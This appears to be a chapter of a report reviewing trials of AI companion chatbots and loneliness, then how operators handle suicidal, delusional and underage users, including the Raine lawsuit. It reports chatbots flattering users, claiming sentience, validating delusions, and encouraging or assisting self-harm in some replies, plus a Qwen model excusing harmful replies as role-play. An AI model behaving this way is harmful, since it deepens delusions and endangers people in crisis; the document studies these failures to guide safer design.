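The same problem can arise inside a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and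 less social, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person started. But participants chose for themselves how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes. A break-up in the second week, for example, might well have made someone both talk more and feel lonelier.

The randomly assigned features made little difference. On a four-point loneliness scale, people who used either of the two voices scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than those who used text, and people assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so these results aren't a good reason for a designer to choose a voice. Average loneliness also fell slightly over the month, but every group had a chatbot, and Fang and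 colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

### One chatbot, four comparisons

Suppose an operator wants to know whether its warm, chatty companion relieves loneliness. It recruits people who average 50 points on a 100-point loneliness scale and randomly assigns them to four groups for a month. In these invented results, the companion's apparent effect depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

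| Group | Loneliness after a month | How the warm companion's users compare |
|---|---|---|
| Warm companion | 49 | 1 point less lonely than when they began |
| Cold, formal chatbot | 52 | 3 points less lonely |
| Life as usual | 47 | 2 points lonelier |
| Daily texts with another person | 43 | 6 points lonelier |

The operator could truthfully advertise that its users became less lonely and did better than users of a colder chatbot. A critic could truthfully reply that the companion made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been, because those without it improved by three points. That group may have improved because spring had arrived, or because they were new students making friends.

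A designer choosing a tone of voice needs the comparison with the cold chatbot. Someone deciding whether to use a companion at all needs the comparison with life as usual, and a university with money to spend on lonely students should also look at the comparison with human texts. Many people in the life-as-usual group will keep using chatbots as before, so the trial measures the effect of additional use. The comparison with human texts assumes an alternative that some users don't have, since a widower awake at three in the morning may have nobody to text.

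### Relief in the short term

The case for companions rests mainly on experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In these experiments, as described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, people talked for 15 minutes to one of several chatbots. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful one without empathy reduced it a little, and one that was helpful, friendly and empathetic reduced it most. According to the abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), contact with another person was the only other activity tested that worked as well as a companion. People who talked to the warm chatbot for 15 minutes a day over a week also reported relief.

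Feeling less lonely for an evening is a benefit, whatever the effect by the end of the month, and people who have nobody to call may not find that relief elsewhere. The experiments also show that the content of the replies matters, because talking to a useless chatbot for the same 15 minutes did not make people feel less lonely.

Other trials find a similar lift in mood, but it seems to fade. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial found that conversations with relationship-seeking chatbots raised people's mood 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than conversations with colder ones did, but this lift shrank from session to session. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a review that pooled 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support. The review found that symptoms of depression and anxiety eased in the short term, with no significant effect in the long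 term. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the long-term result is only weak evidence that the benefit doesn't last.

A product built for well-being may do better than a chatbot built to be liked. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the wellness app that used no emotional pressure when people said goodbye. The app increased students' calmer positive feelings and lessened a decline in some others. The analysis counted everyone assigned to the app, including those who barely opened it, which reduces the risk of mistaking the good mood of its keenest users for an effect of the app. The effect was mainly on positive feelings, so the trial does not show that the app would relieve loneliness.

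### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to test whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to a companion.

The researchers started with an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, and trained a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity. Adding it makes the replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes them more distant. By varying its strength, the researchers made five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Like a persona added through training, this manner is hard for users to override. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to a version,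 which the participants spoke to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed their own emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and grown fonder of the distant ones. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company that tests two personas in a single session would therefore overestimate how much its customers will enjoy the relationship-seeking one.

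Users of the friendly versions scored 6 points higher than users of the distant ones on separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended, and about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Separation distress rose over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined. The researchers also found that 23% of people wanted their chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a distant one, one additional person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the comparison was between friendly versions that discussed emotions and distant ones that discussed politics.

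Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people feel sad at the end of a holiday without depending on it. These figures therefore don't show that nearly a quarter of users become addicted. A comparison group finishing a month of some other pleasant daily activity would have helped to distinguish dependence from ordinary sadness at an ending. But that sadness can't explain why the friendly versions caused more distress than the distant ones, because both ended on the same day.

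Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and dropped at the highest level, perhaps because the model's claims to have feelings and experiences put people off. The median model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unaltered Llama's friendliness to that moderate level.

To measure lasting well-being, Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Users of the friendly and distant versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, both within the range of chance. The margins of error were about 0.05, which rules out anything more than a small benefit from friendliness. The trial could not show whether talking to a chatbot helps or harms people in the first place,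 because both groups used one.

Discussing emotions was slightly worse for emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 SD. People who discussed politics for the month ended in better emotional health than those who had only one conversation, while people who discussed their feelings ended about the same as the single-session group. The researchers therefore interpret the difference as a missed opportunity more than as direct harm, though again people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

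Attachment to a chatbot may also change how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 American adults, who had a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

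In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then were randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even those who had asked for a person. The researchers also went back to the 981 people who had used ChatGPT for 28 days. Daily conversations had shifted their preferences from people towards AI, but only in the group that discussed personal topics.

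### Against life without the chatbot

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports on a French trial, the largest to compare chatbot conversations with ordinary life. The trial included 12,365 adults, according to the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people assigned to talk to AI described the conversations as pleasant, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

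In such a large trial, even a clear result can be small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), planned for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, which the average participant may not have noticed. It is more worrying that all the outcomes moved in the same direction, including the number of meals eaten alone, which people can report more objectively than feelings. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them, so they can't tell whether the time spent, the flattery or the subject caused the harm. Fréget suggested to *Fortune* that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to go out.

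Earlier, smaller trials had found neither harm nor lasting help. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of the size the French researchers were looking for.

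The study did find that Replika users with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the researchers measured only the size of this impact, not whether it was good or bad, so a user who thought Replika had helped a great deal got the same score as one who thought it had done great harm. The result helps identify the people a companion affects most, but doesn't show whether it is good for them.

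Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) gave 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting an unfamiliar student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did but was no better at reducing loneliness, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li thinks what Sam lacked may be the chance for students to give support as well as receive it. Students reciprocated more often with a person than with Sam.

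That explanation fits the results, but the human pairs also met in person at the start, as Lila Metko notes in her summary of the study for the newsletter BrainPost. Some of the benefit may have come from that meeting, or from knowing somebody on campus they might see again. A trial that paired students with strangers in another city would show how much of the benefit came from the texting.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also saw people in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two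 weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again. General mood and well-being did not improve.

Few of these participants treated ChatGPT as a companion. 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in the collected conversations. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the chatbot. An assistant may therefore reduce contact with people just by being useful, and rules about intimate personas would have difficulty preventing that.

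Weaknesses in this trial make its estimate uncertain. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. A small effect that is barely significant in such a trial often turns out smaller in repeat trials. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on a companion for comfort might refuse that offer, so the result is least informative about them.

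### Following users for a year

Trials of a few weeks can't show what happens after the novelty wears off, so other researchers have followed people who use companions by choice. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots.

The biggest cause of the losses was that about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. But those who returned had also begun with lower well-being and used Character.AI less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers tried to correct for this by using each person's first survey to estimate the probability that they would return, then including a term based on that probability in the later analysis. This method, the Heckman correction, can account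 for differences that the survey recorded. It is much less reliable when people leave for unrecorded reasons, such as falling ill or finding a partner.

People who had used the chatbots heavily at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later. At follow-up, heavier users tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for in-person time, chatbot use had no significant remaining link with well-being. They see this as a sign that companions displace human contact.

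The data fit that account but also others. The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and well-being. A user who lost touch with his friends in the spring and turned to Character.AI in the summer would produce the same pattern as one who dropped his friends for the chatbot. A third survey would help establish which came first. Heavy use in the first survey also did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the analysis accounted for how people felt at the start and how much they used chatbots at the end, which gives another reason for doubt.

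Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed people four times over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, so they could better study whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Their 2,149 participants came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and each completed at least one survey, according to the news site PsyPost. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which the researchers measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

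Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and using them may in turn make people lonelier. But the result depends on the questionnaire, which makes it weak evidence for this, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

### Where the findings clash

Of the studies that seem to disagree, the short experiments and the French trial disagree the least, because they measured different things. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues recorded how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, while participants in the French trial reported on their lives after a month. The French participants also found the conversations pleasant. A companion can make a user's evenings easier while also reducing how many they spend with friends.

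The studies seem to disagree more about how much time users spend with other people. That time fell in the French trial and rose when American users gave up AI, but users of the sycophantic chatbot kept up their social lives. The last finding comes from comparing two chatbots that took up the same amount of time. If daily conversation with any chatbot displaces some human contact, both groups will lose the same amount and the comparison will show no difference. Even large trials are therefore a poor test of whether chatbots displace human contact if they vary only the chatbot's personality.

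Researchers also disagree about whether talking about personal matters creates dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot about 9 points more than political ones did. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people who discussed set personal topics than among those who chose their own. The results may also differ because of the comparison groups, since a debate about government policy gives people little to rely on, while people who can talk about anything will pick subjects that matter to them. Kirk's team also measured something milder, wanting to talk over a problem with the chatbot, whereas Fang's team measured distress at being without it.

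Defenders of companions can reasonably reply that the average effect in the French study could be negative even if willing users benefit, because the study assigned conversations at random and many participants would never have chosen to confide in a machine. Shi and colleagues found that people rated emotional support from AI above support from a person only when they had asked for AI. But their study measured how good a five-minute conversation seemed, and in the French study a pleasant conversation did not predict a good month. Researchers could test the reply directly by asking people beforehand whether they want a companion and then randomising only those who say yes.

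On present evidence, an operator can reasonably claim that its companion comforts people for a while, but not that it cures loneliness. The risk to the average adult over a month looks small. The warmest designs seem to make users more attached without any lasting benefit to them.

### Rare harm, children and years of use

Average results provide very little information about rare crises. About 6,000 people talked to AI in the French trial. Even if none of them had suffered a crisis because of it, the true rate could have been as high as one in 2,000, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of people observed. Researchers studying suicides and delusions therefore need transcripts and crisis rates from far more users. Researchers also screen and monitor trial participants for their safety, as Kirk and colleagues did, so a trial may be safer than ordinary use of the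 product.

The trials recruited adults and university students, not schoolchildren, many of whom confide in chatbots. Children's friendships are still forming, so losing a little time with other children might matter more to them than a similar loss would to an adult. A good companion might also help a shy child practise talking to people. Researchers can't infer either effect from studies of adults. Giving an intimate chatbot to children who don't have one would be hard to justify, but researchers could ask teenagers who already use one to stop for two weeks, with their parents' agreement and support available.

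Isolated old people are another gap in the evidence. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, told UBC that companions might be more valuable to them than to students, who have many chances to meet people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That is encouraging, but showing that the chatbot caused the improvement would require a comparison group.

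Chatbot models also change faster than researchers can study them. ChatGPT no longer offers the GPT-4o model that Fang and colleagues tested, and Llama 3.1 is far less capable than the models now behind popular assistants. A more capable companion might give wiser advice and be better at encouraging users to return to their friends, or users might find it harder to stop using.

No trial has followed people through several years of using a companion. The closest evidence comes from the Americans who gave up AI. Loneliness fell most among those who had held a ChatGPT account longest, while the time they normally spent on it each day made no difference. Perhaps the habit of asking a machine first takes years to displace contact with other people. But people chose when to open an account, so Zhao and colleagues can't rule out that early adopters differed from other users from the start.

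## Responding to users in crisis, deluded users and children

Trials with a few thousand participants reveal little about rare crises, but an operator with millions of users will face them every day. It needs a way to notice when a user may be suicidal, psychotic or under 18. The chatbot then has to reply suitably, which may mean dropping its persona, and the operator must decide whether to involve another person.

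### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) appears to contain the newest company figures. They cover suicidal planning, heavy emotional reliance, and possible psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, through delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy, often with grand ideas and little sleep.

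| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly | People, if 900 million do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The numbers of people are the percentages applied to the total number of users, so 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The Australian Psychological Society published the first two results for 800 million users, the figure at the time. The last column uses the 900 million in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and assumes that the percentages have stayed the same. The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. Multiplying a row by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, since many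 of the same people probably return the next week.

These shares do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the federal government's annual survey of drug use and health, and some of those people will tell a chatbot. A weekly share of 0.15% could arise if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, talked thousands of people out of suicide, or made many of them worse. An operator can still use the shares to plan for roughly how often its product will need to respond well.

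### Noticing the signs

The language model may detect distress itself, or the operator may add a safety classifier, a separate model that flags dangerous messages. Both work best when the user is explicit. Ryan McBain and his co-authors put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, after psychiatrists and clinical psychologists helped them rank the questions by risk (Fortune, 2025). The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions but responded inconsistently to slightly more indirect ones. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its own systems had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

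Making a classifier more sensitive creates more false alarms. Suppose it scans the conversations of a million users, of whom 1,500 are planning suicide. At a sensitive setting, it flags 90% of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, producing 1,350 correct flags and almost 10,000 mistaken ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. About half of its flags are then correct, but it misses 600 people instead of 150. These error rates are invented, but any test for a rare condition involves the same trade-off.

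The best setting therefore depends on what happens after a flag. A gentler reply does little harm to someone who was only quoting a song, so the operator can accept many false alarms. The operator needs much stronger evidence before messaging the user's mother.

Some signs of danger are clear only when separate messages are read together. A user might write on Monday that his family would be better off without him, and on Thursday ask a question that would seem harmless from anybody else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases. These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe replies across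 several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Within single long conversations, OpenAI reports a 50% improvement.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which makes these gains hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes that could make the model's later replies worse. They also add to what the company stores about its users' worst moments. Still, if a companion remembers details such as the name of a user's sister for a month, it should also remember that he talked about dying.

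### Choosing a reply to someone who is suicidal

The most cautious approach is for the chatbot to decline to discuss suicide and give a helpline number. An operator can test this easily and defend it afterwards. But the user may have just admitted something they have told nobody else, and an abrupt refusal leaves them alone with it. They may also learn which words end the conversation and stop using them, which makes them harder to help next time.

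A better reply acknowledges the user's pain, asks whether he is safe now, gives no information about methods, suggests a particular person or service to contact, and continues the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, though indulging fantasies of suicide may make things worse. A model that has learned to agree with its user will acknowledge his feelings much more readily than it will disagree with the conclusion he draws from them.

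The same researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings 66.2% of the time, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven replies, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, and they don't describe ordinary users, since all 19 people had reported harm.

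To improve ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI had more than 170 clinicians write ideal answers, rate responses or advise on them. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test, the update complied with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI built such tests from cases its models had handled badly, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. Even a perfect score would not show that every reply was good, because the clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

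An operator can also hand the conversation to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The company said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently. On a companion app, however, a sudden change of manner might make users feel that their confidant has left, so the second model should receive the persona's name and the conversation history.

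### Replying to a delusion

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. The worst reply is to agree with it, but flatly contradicting it can also fail, because a person who feels persecuted may decide that the chatbot has joined his enemies. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model reply takes his fear seriously, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests breathing exercises and people he could call. This approach seems good, but the reply is long, with several headings and lists, and a panicking person may not read to the end.

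Real delusions are often harder to recognise than this one. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. A user with a strange theory of physics may be deluded, mistaken or writing a novel. Treating him as a patient insults him if he is only mistaken. The chatbot can instead explain what is wrong with the physics and suggest that he show the theory to a physicist, which is useful in all three cases.

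The chatbots in the logs usually did the opposite. The researchers used a separate language model to label 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, for 28 kinds of user or chatbot behaviour. On a sample, its labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they told users that the users or their ideas had great significance. They implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

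Romance and claims of sentience tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romance may not have caused this, since someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

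Moore and colleagues recruited many participants through a support group and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Their study is therefore good evidence of what happens in conversations that show signs of delusion, but it can't show how common such conversations are or whether the delusions would have developed without the chatbot.

In a follow-up study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better in the same situations, using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the real history up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and then repeated this from the user's next message. The history always came from the original transcript, so a model's good reply could not make the rest of the conversation safer.

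Every model showed less delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, than the original chatbots. The behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. But much of that drop comes from the researchers selecting conversations in which the original replies were bad. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same histories, it showed the behaviour only 50.3% of the time. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer estimate of progress, and is still large. A newer or larger model isn't always safer, however. A version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed bonds with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

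Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Conversations with companion chatbots commonly run to thousands of messages, so short tests will probably make these chatbots look safer than they are. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason more before answering made no statistically clear difference, which casts some doubt on relying on reasoning models in a crisis.

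### Deciding whether the role-play stops

Unlike a plain assistant, a companion with a persona has to judge whether a user is speaking in character. If a user playing a doomed knight says he wants to die, he may be acting, or he may be using the knight to say how he really feels. A chatbot that leaves character at every mention of death rules out tragic stories and will annoy writers, but one that always stays in character may answer a real confession with a line from the story.

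A model can also excuse harmful replies as fiction, even though the user may not see the conversation that way. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that a Qwen model wrote before its replies, and found that it often justified harmful ones as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

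The operator can have the companion ask, briefly and out of character, whether the user is talking about himself. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless story, but only for a minute. If the user says yes, or if there are other signs of danger, the companion should stop the story but keep talking with him. It can keep its name and warm tone while dropping its invented life and any claim that they could be together after death. If the user says it is only a story and then asks for practical details of a method, the companion should still refuse.

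The same approach suits delusions, except that asking users whether they are role-playing may not work. A person who believes his companion is an imprisoned spirit will sincerely say that this is not a game. In that case the persona itself may be reinforcing the belief, and the companion should say that it is a program and stop playing the part until he is well.

### Bringing in another person

A helpline is the easiest kind of human help to offer, but the number has to work in the user's country. The user decides whether to call, and many will ignore the number. The companion can make a call more likely by offering to help plan what to say, and it should ask about the call afterwards.

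Alerting someone the user knows is more intrusive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which an adult user names another adult, who must accept the role. If an automated monitor detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message, with none of the transcript, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user.

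The human review should prevent many false alarms, and an alert is less of a betrayal because the user chose the contact. But an hour can be too long in an emergency. The feature also doesn't help users who never turned it on or have nobody to name, and these probably include the loneliest users. OpenAI has not said how many people have enrolled or how contacts responded to alerts.

For teenagers, a parent takes the contact's place. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who link their account to their child's receive alerts when ChatGPT detects acute distress. A parent can take a child to a doctor that evening, which no chatbot can do. But some children are in distress because of a parent, for example one who hits them or would throw them out for being gay. A reviewer who sees signs of this should be able to send the child to a children's helpline instead. Teenagers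 who know about the alerts may also confide in another chatbot. (Whether to contact the police, especially about threats to other people, is a separate decision with different risks.)

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) say that he first used ChatGPT for homework, and that over several months it came to validate, encourage and assist his suicide planning. In the complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

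The family alleges that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and that it gave him information about methods, sometimes offering crisis resources but often not. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. We can't tell what happened from the counts alone, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. But if the figure of 377 is right, the system repeatedly detected the danger. It lacked a step that used those flags to stop the harmful replies or alert a person.

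OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It said in its court filing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, since its rules prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

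Both accounts of the chats could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and those answers can harm even someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts. The argument about misuse doesn't help designers, because a person in crisis won't check the terms of service. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but it did not admit fault in this case. It later reported that its newer models stayed over 95% reliable in long test conversations chosen to be difficult.

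A California court has since grouped many such lawsuits into one proceeding, which included 33 cases by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, so the Raines' account remains an allegation.

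### Finding out who is a child

Parental controls and stricter rules for children only work if the operator knows which users are children. The simplest method, age declaration, asks users for their date of birth. It reveals almost nothing else about them, but a 13-year-old can get past it by entering an earlier birth year.

Age-estimation software guesses a user's age from either their behaviour or a selfie. The behavioural method, which OpenAI began introducing in ChatGPT in January 2026, uses signals such as the subjects a user raises and the hours when the account is active. Most users don't have to do anything, but the operator must analyse their conversations, and the software could mistake a teacher who asks about school exams for a child. In 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate face-based software was wrong by about three years on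 average for visa photographs, so it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Errors were usually larger for women's faces.

Even a fairly accurate age-estimation system makes many mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 of an app's million users are under 18, and that the system misjudges one person in ten in each age group. It will treat 10,000 children as adults and 90,000 adults as children. An operator can catch more of the children by requiring users to look at least 25, but then many more young adults will have to prove their age some other way.

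That usually means an identity check, in which the user photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to prove it is theirs. This is the most accurate method, though a child can borrow an older brother's licence and some adults have no suitable document. It is also the most dangerous if the records leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted in disputes about their age. A leak from a companion app could link users' legal names to their sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts. To reduce this risk, the operator can use a separate company that checks the document, deletes it and reports only whether the person is over 18.

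Developers could reasonably start by estimating users' ages, give the safer version to anyone whose age is in doubt, and require an identity check only from adults who want something restricted, such as sexual role-play. Adults wrongly given the safer version lose little if it is still good. Crisis support should never depend on age, because a suicidal 30-year-old needs a careful reply as much as a teenager does.

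### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In October 2025, Character.AI went beyond changing its replies to teenagers and announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and offered other features, such as making videos and stories. It also said it would introduce age estimation, since children could avoid a ban based only on declared ages by lying. The company was already facing a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its characters.

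The case for the ban is that open-ended companionship is the part of the product most likely to create attachment, and nobody has shown how to make it safe for children over months of use. But the ban also takes away a harmless pastime from many teenagers and a source of comfort from some. Teenagers who were already attached had less than a month to prepare, and they may have reacted as Replika's users did when Luka removed a feature overnight.

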